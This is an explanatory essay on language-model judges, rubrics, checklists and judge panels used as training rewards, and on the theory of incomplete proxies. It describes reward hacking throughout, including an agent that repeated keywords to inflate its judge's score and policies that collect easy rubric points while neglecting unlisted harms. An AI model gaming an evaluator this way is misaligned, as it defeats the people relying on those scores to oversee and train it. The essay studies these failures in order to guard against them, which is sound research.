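# Rubrics, checklists and panels of judges as defences against what a language-model judge ignores

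## The problem and the three defences

A language-model judge is a language model that scores an answer, a plan or an outcome in place of a person. Developers turned to such judges because human graders are slow and expensive and often disagree, and because older automatic metrics, which compare a text with a reference or a fixed rule, work poorly on open-ended writing. The judge receives the item to evaluate and some context, such as instructions or a reference answer, and returns a score, a preference between two candidates or a critique. Developers first used these verdicts mostly to rank finished models. According to *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026), they now also use them to filter synthetic training data and to supply rewards for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

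When a judge's scores are used as the reward in training, a flaw in the judge changes the model itself, rather than just producing a wrong ranking of finished models.

### How a judge's score shapes a model

Researchers call the model that writes the answers the policy. The simplest way to steer it with a judge is best-of-N selection, in which the policy writes N answers to the same question, the judge scores them, and the developer keeps the top one. This leaves the policy itself unchanged. Reinforcement learning also uses the scores to adjust the policy's parameters. Much of this work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *COPO* (2025) explains that GRPO samples several answers to one prompt, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

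Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, used judges both to pick among answers and to train policies on medical and scientific questions. Letting the judge pick among answers improved the results without any training. When they trained policies, a more accurate judge did not reliably produce a better policy. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is evidently different from its usefulness as a training target.

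The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Optimization pressure is how hard anyone searches or trains for a high score. Picking the best of four answers applies a little, and thousands of training steps apply a lot. Selection alone can be enough to make the score diverge from what people want. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), judges picked among 1,920 candidate solutions to programming problems, 16 at a time. Their scores diverged from the results of unit tests, the small programs that check whether code works, although no model had been trained to raise those scores. Whether a judge scored too high or too low depended on how strict its instructions were, not on whether the code was correct.

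An optimizer can find a judge's weakness without being directed to it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a self-improving agent whose judge happened to be sensitive to certain keywords. The record of the agent's earlier changes contained no sign of this, but the optimizer found it because repeating the keywords was an easier way to raise the score than becoming more precise. On this account, an optimizer favours the areas where the judge's scores diverge from performance on the task, because the score is easiest to raise there.

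### The hospital and its night shift

Suppose a town wants a new plan for its hospital. A policy model proposes plans, and a judge scores how much residents would approve of each. The score depends on waiting time and cost but not on the night staff's workload, perhaps because most residents never meet those staff.

With five candidate plans, the winner may well treat the night staff decently by luck. When the policy proposes thousands, the winning plan has four nurses doing the night work of ten, on a rota that nobody could keep up for a year. The hospital has a fixed budget and a fixed number of nurses, so moving a nurse from the night shift to a daytime clinic shortens the waits that residents notice. That raises the plan's score, and the judge deducts nothing for the gap left at night. The search therefore favours plans that overwork the night staff, even though nothing in it was aimed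 at them.

The workload in this story is a neglected consideration, meaning that it matters to the people the hospital serves but does not change the judge's score. When the proxy rises while the thing people wanted gets worse, researchers call this reward hacking. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) warned that a system whose objective covers only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) later proved a version of this for a world of limited resources.

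The word "often" in Russell's claim matters. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that the claim is likely to hold when the system maximizes the variables it counts, but that this is less obvious when those variables only have to reach ordinary values. For example, a hospital plan that must keep waits under four hours puts little strain on the night shift, while a plan that must achieve the shortest possible waits puts a lot of strain on it.

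A judge that takes workload into account can still misjudge it, for example by reading the phrase "flexible night rota" and raising the plan's score for being kind to staff. This differs from neglect, in which the judge ignores workload altogether. The two faults can be told apart by changing only the night rota and scoring the plan again. If the score doesn't change, the judge neglects workload, and if it moves too little or in the wrong direction, the judge misjudges it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction for judges that work from a written list of criteria. It separates cases in which the judge credits a criterion that the answer fails to meet from cases in which the list leaves something out.

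The distinction matters because a remedy for one fault may do nothing for the other. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports six rounds of work on a judge of code quality, which its developers compared with expert labels on 54 software repositories. Agreement with the experts plateaued despite tighter score definitions and extra verification steps, until the developers had the judge write its reasons before its score. That change raised exact agreement by 9.3 percentage points, to about 52%, with the criteria unchanged. The best order is not settled, since Zhang and colleagues generally got better results when the verdict came before the critique. Repairs like this can help a judge assess waiting times and costs more accurately, but even a judge that assesses both perfectly will still pass the plan that wrecks the night shift.

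Sometimes the judge isn't given the evidence it needs. An ordinary judge works only from the text it receives, and a plan may contain nothing about rotas. You et al. survey judges that can search for missing evidence, for instance by opening files or running code. Such a judge could fetch the hospital's rota if something prompted it to look.

### Listing, rubrics and panels

One defence is to make the judge list the affected parties and considerations before it reaches a verdict. *SafetyAnalyst* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) does this to decide whether a chatbot should answer a prompt. A model first lists everyone the answer might affect. For each party, it lists actions that could harm or benefit them and the effects of each action, then labels every effect by likelihood, severity and immediacy. A separate formula with 28 adjustable weights turns all this into one harmfulness score.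 The large models that produced the training data named more than ten parties per prompt on average. For a question about what set off the Rwandan genocide, the example list includes the user, the AI's developers, survivors' families and human rights organizations.

For the hospital plan, a judge prompted this way would probably list "night staff" along with patients and taxpayers, but the entry might not affect the score. When Li and colleagues fitted their weights to 500 prompts, half labelled harmful and half benign, effects marked as unlikely ended up with weights near zero. If the judge lists the night nurses' exhaustion but labels it unlikely, a formula with those weights leaves the ranking of the plans almost unchanged.

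A rubric fixes the considerations in advance. It is a written list of criteria, usually weighted, against which the judge scores an answer; a checklist is a rubric of yes-or-no items. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such lists into a training signal. For each prompt *x* they have a rubric of *k* criteria. The judge decides whether the policy's answer *ŷ* meets criterion *j*, which gives a value *c<sub>j</sub>* of 1 or 0, and each criterion has a weight *w<sub>j</sub>*. The reward is the weighted fraction of criteria met:

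$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Their rubrics had 7 to 20 items, with a weight of 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. Pitfall items, which an answer satisfies by avoiding a mistake, had a weight of 0.9.

A short rubric for the hospital might have two essential items (typical waits under two hours, costs within budget), one important item (the maternity ward stays open) and one optional item (a timetable for residents). The weights add up to 3.0. The harsh plan, which overworks the night staff, meets every item and scores 1.0. A gentler plan, which keeps ten nurses on nights and misses the waiting-time target, scores 2.0/3.0, or 0.67. Adding "no nurse works more than four nights in a row" as a second important item lowers the harsh plan's score to 3.0/3.7, or 0.81, and raises the gentle plan's to 2.7/3.7,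 or 0.73, so the harsh plan still wins. Even making the new item essential only ties the two plans, at 0.75 each. So a rubric can include a consideration and leave the winner unchanged, at least until the search finds a plan that meets all five items.

Someone also has to write the rubric, and Gunjal and colleagues had language models write most of theirs from reference answers. One of their aims is comprehensive coverage, where coverage means the share of important considerations that a rubric or judge takes into account. They note that the quality of the rubric depends on the quality of the reference. If the reference plan for the hospital omits nights, the rubric may omit them too. The use of rubrics has spread despite this limitation. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) find rubric-like criteria in the technical reports for the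 Chinese models Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4.

A panel pools the scores or votes of several judges, in the hope that one will notice what another misses. The judges can run on different models. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) combined three fairly small models from three companies. They took a vote when the verdict was "right" or "wrong" and an average when it was a score from 1 to 5. They did this mainly to reduce bias, because a single judge tends to favour answers from its own model family and judges from other families can dilute that preference.

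Judges can also differ in role or viewpoint. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which one agent argues that a summary of a contract leaves out certain clauses, a second defends the summary, and a judge decides between them. You and colleagues describe AgentsBench, a system in which professional and lay judges each recommend a sentence before they deliberate. The same survey excludes panels whose judges are given different names but all repeat the same overall scoring task. Telling a model "you are a night nurse" may or may not change what it looks at.

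A panel's verdict also depends on how its scores are pooled. Suppose judges representing patients, taxpayers and night nurses give the harsh hospital plan 9, 9 and 2 out of 10, and each give the gentle plan 7. The gentle plan wins on average score, 7 to 6.7, but loses a majority vote two to one. If all three judges overlook the night shift, no pooling rule can correct the omission.

### Does the gap close or move?

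On an optimistic view, coverage grows until what is left out hardly matters. The most important considerations tend to come to mind early, so the omissions should matter less as the list grows. Many omissions are also related to something already on the list. For example, exhausted nurses make mistakes, so a criterion about patient safety would cover some of the harm to the night shift even if nobody had thought of the nurses.

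The rival view is that optimization pressure moves to whatever is still left out. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, another Alignment Forum article, argues that when a rule forbids one bad option, the optimizer's next-best option is often a similar one that the rule doesn't cover. An AI that maximizes happiness and is forbidden to administer heroin is very likely to find another chemical with much the same effect. In the hospital example, each new rule works as intended, but the plan that follows is nearly as bad as the last. A limit on consecutive nights leads to sixteen-hour shifts, a limit on hours leads to nurses who also do the cleaning, and a rule against that shifts the load to the ambulance crews.

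The two sides disagree mostly about whether the argument's two conditions hold. The first is that the search covers a space too rich for anyone to describe completely. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet this condition, so a ban on the centre square is final, because a person can check every other square. The second is that the objective leaves out part of what people value, and the article accepts that an objective with truly full coverage would end the problem. Even if both conditions hold, some neighbours may be less harmful than others. Pressure could move each time but do less damage each time, and then both views would be partly right.

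An experiment to decide between the two views would train policies against rubrics of different lengths and measure something that none of the rubrics mentions. The optimistic view predicts that harm to unlisted considerations falls as the rubric grows, and stays low when the policy trains for longer or the judge chooses from more candidates. If optimisation pressure instead moves to whatever the rubric omits, listed items should improve while unlisted ones get worse, and adding a missing item should cause about as much damage elsewhere. A rising rubric score is consistent with both views, so it cannot decide between them. Evidence that a judge notices more on a fixed set of plans only partly supports the optimistic view, because nobody has yet searched for plans that exploit what the judge still misses.

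Whatever a rubric leaves out has to be measured without the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues, who report reward hacking even under a strong judge, had other models compare answers without seeing the criteria. This is cheap, but if a rubric for hospital plans omits the night shift, a model comparing the plans may overlook it for the same reason the rubric's author did, while the night staff would notice the omission.

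## What theory says about an incomplete list

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a person who can change the world only through a robot and cannot tell the robot everything that matters. The world has *L* numerical attributes, and the person's true value rises with every one. The robot maximizes a proxy that depends on only *J* of them, with *J* < *L*. A rubric that omits an attribute is a proxy of this kind, and so is the score of a judge that neglects one.

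A resource constraint, like the hospital's budget, prevents the robot from making every attribute high at once. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest level it can reach.

The paper's example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four attributes' values can add up to at most 100. True value eventually falls below its starting level, whichever two attributes the designers put in the proxy.

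### Two theorems

The first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state as the robot maximizes its proxy, every attribute the proxy doesn't mention is at its minimum in that state. Suppose one of these attributes, the night shift, were still above its minimum. The robot could cut it slightly and spend the freed resources on something the proxy does mention. That would raise the score, so the state would not be final.

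This argument assumes that the proxy and the resource constraint are both continuous and strictly increasing. More of any listed attribute therefore always earns a higher score, and giving up a little of anything frees resources for anything else. The argument also assumes that the process converges. The proof makes no reference to true value, so the theorem also covers a proxy built on something people don't value in itself but believe to be correlated with what they do value, as Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization*.

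How much harm an attribute at its floor does depends on how low the floor is. The second theorem gives the condition under which the damage has no limit, called compactness. It requires that, for any level of true value, the states that reach that level and satisfy the resource constraint form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction either breaks the resource constraint or brings true value below that level. Under this condition, for any incomplete proxy and any level of true value, however bad, full optimization ends at or below that level if the floor under an unmentioned attribute is low enough. Compactness is also necessary, because without it a robot can maximize some incomplete proxy while true value keeps returning to a tolerable level.

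The proof starts with the set of feasible states whose true value is at least the chosen level. Because this set is closed and bounded, one of its states has the highest proxy score. From there, if an unlisted attribute is still above its minimum, the robot can lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a listed one. The new state scores higher than any state in the set, so it lies outside the set and its true value is below the chosen level. A robot that maximizes the score will eventually exceed the best score in the set, and from then on true value stays below the chosen level.

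Neth has two objections to the second theorem. First, a floor may be high enough to prevent the damage. In Neth's example, the attributes are happiness *x* and beauty *y*, true value is their sum, and resources limit 2<sup>*x*</sup> + 2<sup>*y*</sup> to 20. If both start at 2, maximizing happiness alone takes beauty to its floor of 0 and happiness to about 4.25, so true value rises from 4 to 4.25. If both start at 3, true value falls from 6 to 4.25. Second, compactness excludes any true value with a lower bound, but optimizing a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

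Neth suggests a simpler condition, called Actual Balance. It holds when some unmentioned attribute is above its floor today and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Together with the first theorem, this implies that full optimization leaves people worse off than when they started. For the hospital, the condition would mean that no improvement in waiting times could make up for the worst possible night shift, which seems true of most hospitals.

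### Four attributes and a budget

A small example puts numbers on this. Let true value be *s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub> + *s*<sub>3</sub> + *s*<sub>4</sub>, and let the resource constraint be

$$e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}+e^{s_4}\le 4$$

Because of the exponentials, each further unit of an attribute uses more of the budget than the last. All four attributes start at 0, which uses the whole budget and is also the best possible state. The robot maximizes the sum of the attributes on its list.

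With one attribute listed and a floor of −10, the other three drop to the floor, where they use almost none of the budget. The listed attribute rises to about 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4. True value is then 1.39 − 30, or −28.6. The other cases work the same way:

| Attributes listed | True value, floor at −10 | True value, floor at −20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −28.6 | −58.6 |
| 2 | −18.6 | −38.6 |
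| 3 | −9.1 | −19.1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, each addition to the list must help, because the proxy gives the listed attributes their correct weights. The robot finds the best state available with the unlisted attributes at their floors, and listing one more attribute only widens its choice.

But one omission can undo the gain from a longer list. Suppose only the fourth attribute has a floor of −20, perhaps because it stands for patients' lives and the others stand for their comfort. A list of the first three attributes then gives −19.1, while a list of only two that includes the fourth gives −18.6. So the number of considerations on a rubric is a poor measure of its safety unless the omitted ones are about equally dangerous.

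Most of the damage also comes late. With one attribute listed, reaching half of the possible gain in score lowers true value by only about 0.5, if the other three attributes share the loss evenly. At 99% of the possible gain, true value is about −10.6, and the last 1% takes it down to −28.6. Near the end, the robot lowers an unlisted attribute from −9 to −10 to raise the listed one by about 0.00002. A short training run might stop well before this point, but anyone watching only the score would see almost no change while true value fell sharply.

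### When a longer list does harm

Any fixed, finite list of criteria will fail for some conceivable set of values. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports a proof by Gupta and colleagues (2025) that for any such list, some true reward function has zero correlation with the rubric's score. The survey concludes that criteria should vary with the task. But the proof covers all possible reward functions, including ones that match nobody's values, so it doesn't show how well a good list serves the values people actually have.

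Adding a criterion can also harm an unlisted quality that was safe before. Suppose a rubric rewards only accuracy, and answers can become more accurate without becoming longer. The policy then has no incentive to pad its answers, so concision is safe. Now suppose the rubric also rewards completeness, and each unit of completeness gained takes away two units of concision. A policy that gains five units of completeness loses ten of concision. Its score rises by five, but readers who value the two qualities equally are five units worse off.

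This can't happen in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because every attribute there competes with every other, so concision would have been at its minimum from the start. In practice, many attributes don't compete until a criterion rewards trading one for the other. Adding concision to the rubric as well solves the problem only if its weight is more than half that of completeness, since below that padding still raises the score.

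Real rubrics also tend to reward answers for what they contain. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 rubric items for 500 prompts and found that these presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight. They suggest this matters because a rubric's author can list the facts and warnings an answer should contain but can hardly list every way it might be bloated, misleading or overconfident.

A harmless-looking criterion can change which answer wins. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question whose correct answer is "Canberra". The rubric has one criterion for correctness and two for style, all with equal weight, so a correct answer that fails both style criteria scores 1/3 and a wrong answer that meets both scores 2/3.

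Such criteria are hard to spot by reading the rubric, and much easier to spot in the answers it rewards. Yang and colleagues had a language model add a plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from three public benchmarks, then asked two other models which version was better. The models picked the original between 15% and 72% of the time when they compared the rubrics' text, depending on the model and the benchmark, and between 65% and 91% of the time when they compared answers written to satisfy each version.

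### Holding things still, and revising often

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove results that favour the defences. In the simplest, the robot must leave every unlisted attribute unchanged. If the proxy equals true value when those attributes stay at their present levels, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true value, and an incomplete list does no harm. This condition is hard to meet because there are many such attributes and nobody has written them down. A penalty for moving far from the starting model is a rough substitute, since it limits all changes, including changes to unlisted attributes.

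Another result concerns which attributes to list. The sensitivity of an attribute is how much true value changes per unit of resources spent on it:

$$\text{sensitivity}_i=\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

Here *U* is true value and *C* is the resource constraint. If the proxy includes the *J* attributes with the highest sensitivities, any small enough move from the starting point that raises the proxy also raises true value. After a short step, the person recalculates the sensitivities and updates the list. Repeating this guarantees that true value keeps rising until the *J* + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive.

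In the four-attribute example, suppose the first attribute starts at −2 and the other three at about 0.25 each, so that true value is −1.24. The first attribute's sensitivity is about 7.4 and the others' is about 0.8. A proxy that mentions only the first attribute now increases true value at first. If the robot raises that attribute to 0 by taking resources equally from the other three, true value rises to 0, the best possible. If nobody revises the proxy at that point, the robot keeps raising the first attribute and true value eventually falls to −28.6.

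The guarantee depends on the optimizer being efficient, meaning that it lowers an unmentioned attribute only when doing so raises the proxy. An optimizer without this restriction might severely reduce an unlisted attribute for a tiny gain. The paper shows that a person facing the worst such optimizer can do no better than switch it off at once. Neth objects that anyone who can measure the sensitivity of every attribute could measure true value and would not need a proxy.

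Neth prefers a remedy that requires less knowledge. People maximize the best proxy they have, stop when things get worse, and then look for a better proxy. They need to know only whether true value is rising or falling. Even that can be hard to tell, since the effects of optimization may be delayed and true value may fall for unrelated reasons. If a hospital's night nurses start to resign a year after a new rota begins, the rota may be the cause, or a rival hospital may have raised its pay.

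### The case for weak incentives

Economists studied the same problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drop curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills to concentrate on what the tests covered, and argued for a fixed wage instead.

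Holmstrom and Milgrom's model backs the critics under certain conditions. Suppose a worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. When the employer can measure the first task exactly, or the worker doesn't mind risk, the best payment per unit of the measured task is

$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

*B*<sub>1</sub> and *B*<sub>2</sub> are the benefits to the employer of a little more of each task. The fraction, calculated from the worker's costs of effort, is how much unmeasured work each extra unit of measured work displaces. The payment is therefore the benefit of the measured task minus the value of the work it displaces. In the example of completeness and concision, both benefits are 1 and the displacement is two, so the formula gives 1 − 2 = −1. It would be better to penalize completeness slightly than to reward it. If the two tasks help each other,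 the fraction is negative and the formula gives a larger payment, so a rubric can reward a criterion more strongly when pursuing it also improves what the rubric omits.

In an extreme case, it is best to offer no incentive at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a homeowner who can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not their courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured work, and time spent on one activity is time lost to the other, the best contract pays a fixed wage. This holds even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk, because any bonus for punctuality would draw all the effort away from the rest.

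For a language model, the nearest equivalent of a fixed wage is weak optimization pressure, such as fewer candidates or a shorter training run. The contractor's case assumes that a person on a fixed wage still does a reasonable amount of work and will divide it as the employer asks. The analogy would therefore hold for a policy that already writes sensible hospital plans before training. If a policy neglects the night shift from the outset, weak pressure would leave that neglect in place.

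Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend constraints where measurement is poor. An employer who can't reward an important task can forbid the activities that compete with it. They find that splitting jobs helps too, so that one worker does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest. For the hospital, a developer could apply the first idea by fixing the night staffing level before the search begins, or the second by letting the search optimize only the clinic timetable.

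Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI. The AI they model weights each dimension of quality by a mixture of the score's weight and the designer's true weight. If the score makes up 80% of the mixture, an unlisted dimension, which has no weight in the score, keeps 20% of its true weight. It therefore gets too little effort, but not necessarily the minimum.

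A policy can also put the wrong amount of effort into listed dimensions. For example, it writes too much when the score rises with length but readers want brevity. Wang and Huang put the dividing line between too much and too little effort where the score's weight on a dimension equals its true weight. But because effort is limited, the outcome depends on how inflated a weight is compared with the others, so a slightly overweighted dimension can still lose effort to a badly overweighted one.

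Their model gives some support to the hope that a longer list will also help the dimensions it omits. When the same work improves both a listed and an unlisted dimension, as careful reasoning improves both accuracy and coherence, rewarding the listed one also improves the unlisted one. This reduces the shortfall, but some remains wherever the overlap is imperfect. They also argue that better coverage makes better absorption of the designer's aims more valuable, and vice versa.

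Wang and Huang are more pessimistic about systems that use tools, because tools can interact in pairs. Ten tools make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. If a fixed share of the pairs raises new questions of quality, and evaluation effort grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of quality that the evaluation covers falls towards zero. Wang and Huang argue that a single judge can't solve this by assessing the whole result without listing every interaction, because one score is only one dimension of feedback. This argument is unconvincing, because a single score can cover many dimensions as long as each of them affects it. True value is also a single number, and a judge that reported it exactly would neglect no dimension of quality.

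### Criteria that stop paying

Many rubrics consist of pass-or-fail criteria, which break the assumption that the proxy is strictly increasing. If a criterion requires typical waits to be under two hours, shortening them further doesn't raise the score. The robot can still take resources from the night shift, but it can't use them to raise its score once the criterion is met, so the proof of the first theorem fails.

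Yang and colleagues prove something that shows what could happen instead. They assume that training produces a policy whose answers always satisfy the whole rubric, and that this policy otherwise stays as close as possible to the initial one. They measure closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The trained policy is then

$$\pi_r(y \mid x)=\pi(y \mid x,\; y \text{ satisfies } r)$$

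where π is the initial policy, *x* the question, *y* an answer and *r* the rubric. This is the policy you would get by sampling answers from the initial model and throwing away every one that fails. It has no tendency to push unlisted things to their floors.

Qualities missing from the list can still get worse. Suppose an initial model writes 1,000 hospital plans, of which 200 understaff the night shift. Only 100 plans meet the waiting-time target, and 60 of those do so by understaffing nights. After ideal training for that target, 60% of plans will understaff nights, up from 20%. The loss is real but limited, and its size depends on how the initial model tends to meet the target.

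A higher pass mark increases the loss of true value. In the four-attribute example, requiring the first attribute to reach 0.5 lowers true value by at least 0.23, and requiring it to reach 1.3 lowers true value by at least 5.3. These minimum losses occur when the other three attributes share the loss evenly. The score is just as high when those three attributes are all at their minimum, so the protection comes from staying close to the initial policy, not from the pass mark alone.

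Training also rarely reaches the point where a policy has nothing more to gain from any criterion. The trained policy that Mahmoud and colleagues examined still failed more than half of its presence-based criteria. While some criteria remain unmet, a policy can raise its score by taking resources from whatever the rubric omits. When the judge is unsure, a policy can also raise its expected score by doing better than the pass mark requires. If a plan with waits of just under two hours passes 90% of the time and one with waits of an hour passes 99% of the time, the expected score keeps rising as waits get shorter, and the proxy is again close to strictly increasing.

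Pass-or-fail criteria have a further weakness when the score adds them up. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares two criteria for medical answers that earn the same reward: deciding correctly how urgently a patient needs care, and reminding the patient to drink enough water. The first takes clinical reasoning that the policy can't reliably do, while the second takes almost no effort. Maximizing the expected sum therefore favours collecting the easy points first, however little they matter. To check this incentive without any training, the researchers altered an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward considerably, but naming only the general topic didn't raise it. So even a criterion on the right subject may reward an answer that names the right item without analysing it.

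### Pooling scores that ignore the same thing

The theory's implication for panels takes only a few lines to prove. Let *f*<sub>1</sub> to *f*<sub>*m*</sub> be the scores of *m* judges, and let the panel's score be some function *A* of them:

$$P=A(f_1,\dots,f_m)$$

Suppose none of the judges' scores changes when the night staff's workload changes and everything else stays the same. Then the inputs to *A* don't change, so neither does *P*, whether *A* is an average, a minimum, a median or a majority vote. The spread between the judges' scores, which a developer might use as a warning sign, doesn't change either. Neth makes the general point that doing well on a set of proxies does not protect a feature that none of them measures.

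The first theorem also applies when judges' scores are pooled. Suppose each judge's score rises strictly with every attribute it covers. Moving resources away from an attribute that no judge covers can then raise every judge's score, which raises both the average and the minimum. Full optimization therefore drives that attribute to its lowest possible value, as it would with a single judge. A panel can cover only the attributes that at least one of its members covers. If the members' blind spots overlap, as measured correlations between judges suggest they often do, the panel may cover little more than a single judge.

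If one judge does respond to workload, the pooling rule determines how much that judge affects the result. In the earlier hospital panel, where only the nurses' judge objected to the harsh plan, the gentle plan barely won on the average and lost the vote. If each plan instead receives the lowest score any judge gave it, the gentle plan wins 7 to 2. Taking the minimum gives the most weight to a single objection, but it also lets one mistaken judge defeat a good plan.

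### A complete list with the wrong weights

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that a proxy can be catastrophic even if it includes everything that matters. They study proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but trade one attribute against another at the wrong rate. They call a proxy η-catastrophic if unlimited optimization brings the expected true value down to η or lower, whatever the optimization method and starting distribution.

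When the set of possible states is bounded, such a proxy exists if and only if the true value is η or less at some state on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where improving one attribute means worsening another. The paper's example is an AI that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and cares about both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction. One point on the frontier has the most meals and no satisfaction, and some proxy that rises with both attributes has its maximum there.

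In the four-attribute example, the worst state on the frontier has a true value of −28.6, the same as with a list of one attribute. So a complete list can in principle do as much damage as a list with three omissions. But if the proxy is a weighted sum, the first attribute must have about 88,000 times the weight of each of the others for this to happen. With 97 times the weight, true value ends at −8.3, slightly better than leaving one attribute off a correctly weighted list. With twice the weight, the loss is only 0.2. Ordinary weighting errors do far less damage here than omissions, which is an argument for longer lists.

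That reassurance depends on the shape of the frontier. In the example, each extra unit of an attribute requires a larger sacrifice than the last, which discourages extremes. If the restaurant always had to give up the same number of meals for one more unit of satisfaction, maximizing a weighted sum with slightly wrong weights could put the whole budget into meals.

Cross and colleagues say they prove only that catastrophic proxies exist, not how often training would produce one. Unlike an incomplete list, a complete one guarantees that the optimizer at least heads for the Pareto frontier and doesn't sacrifice one attribute without gaining on another. Cross and colleagues suggest limiting the optimization itself. One candidate is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. It picks at random from a top-scoring fraction of the options instead of taking the best one. For the hospital,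 that might mean drawing a plan from the best-scoring tenth, where the plan with four nurses on nights would be one of many.

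## Studies of people who list what matters

The harm from an incomplete list depends on what it omits, and we can't work out from theory how much real lists omit. People write most of the rubrics that researchers treat as a reference, including those researchers compare with model-generated rubrics. Psychologists and decision analysts have measured how complete people's lists are, usually lists of their own aims, which should be easier to write than a list of what matters to everyone a hospital serves.

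### What people miss on their own lists

In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked MBA students to write down every objective relevant to choosing a business school. The students then ticked the objectives that mattered to them on a master list of 28 possible objectives, which the researchers had compiled by brainstorming and talking to earlier students. Finally, they matched their own entries to the ticked items. A ticked item without a match was something a student cared about but had not thought of.

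Of 84 students, 62 completed the forms correctly. They ticked 13.6 objectives on average. They had generated 6.0 of these themselves and recognized the other 7.6 only when they saw the master list, so their own lists covered about 44% of the objectives they ticked. All of them had already chosen a business school in real life.

Students were more likely to think of their most important objectives than the others, but most still missed some. On average, they thought of 3.6 of their own top five unaided. 71% missed at least one of the five, and 10% missed the objective they ranked first. Low effort doesn't seem to explain the omissions, since students who wrote short lists did not recognize more items afterwards than students who wrote long ones.

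These students ranked their objectives just after finding out which ones they had missed, which may have influenced the ranking. In a second study, 70 executive MBA students picked their ten most important objectives and ranked them a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. On average, they had generated 6.6 relevant objectives and missed 7.7, and 35% had missed their most important one. Within the top ten, the missed objectives ranked only slightly lower on average (5.8) than the ones the students had generated (5.1).

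In the third study, Bond and colleagues gave 28 students who were choosing a summer internship a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder and encouragement to consult other people. Benjamin Franklin had suggested a reason to allow more time when he wrote in 1772 that choices are hard partly because the reasons for and against don't all come to mind at once. The students still listed, on average, only 6.8 of the 14.8 objectives they later called important. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the missed objectives at 6.8 and their own at 7.4. They rated a bogus objective, included as a check, at 2.9, so they weren't simply approving whatever they saw.

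The counts probably overstate the loss where entries overlap. The internship list had separate entries for enhancing a résumé and for becoming more attractive to employers, and a student who listed one had largely covered the other. But students were also generous in matching, which hides some omissions. One counted having multicultural coworkers as a match for opportunities to meet senior managers.

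Overlap between objectives is less reassuring if people leave out whole areas. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), the same researchers divided each master list into four categories. Students in the first study had generated 2.60 objectives in their best category and 0.58 in their worst, compared with the 1.84 and 1.36 expected if omissions were evenly spread. This comparison exaggerates the effect because the researchers ranked each student's categories by how many objectives the student had generated, and even someone who forgot items at random would have a best and a worst category. Still, students' explanations also suggest that they overlooked whole areas. When the researchers asked why they had missed objectives for choosing a poster, 49% of the 78 who gave usable answers described thinking too narrowly, and 36% described not thinking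 hard enough.

The master list was incomplete too. Students in the first study wrote an average of 1.8 objectives that matched nothing on it, and the researchers added three popular ones for the second study, including an obvious one, the school's ranking. Measuring a rubric's coverage against a reference rubric has the same problem, because a consideration missing from both doesn't count as an omission.

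### Twelve executives and one list

The 2008 paper also describes a real company, Seagate Technology, a maker of disc drives that had bought about a dozen software firms and wanted to combine them. Keeney interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them with categories such as customers, shareholders and society, and sent each one a written list to correct. The combined list had 39 specific objectives, and the executives agreed that it represented what the new company wanted. On average, each executive had named 14.2 of the objectives, or 36%, and only one had named more than half.

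The executives missed different objectives, so pooling their lists helped a great deal. Based on the paper's table of who named what, three executives picked at random would together name about 72% of the 39 objectives, and six would name about 90%. If each executive had omitted objectives independently and at random, the figures would be 74% and 93%.

All 12 executives named at least one objective about building the best software organization, but only half named any about customers, and only one named any about society. Only three of the 39 objectives were named by just one executive, so a thirteenth executive would probably have added little, though a customer might have added more.

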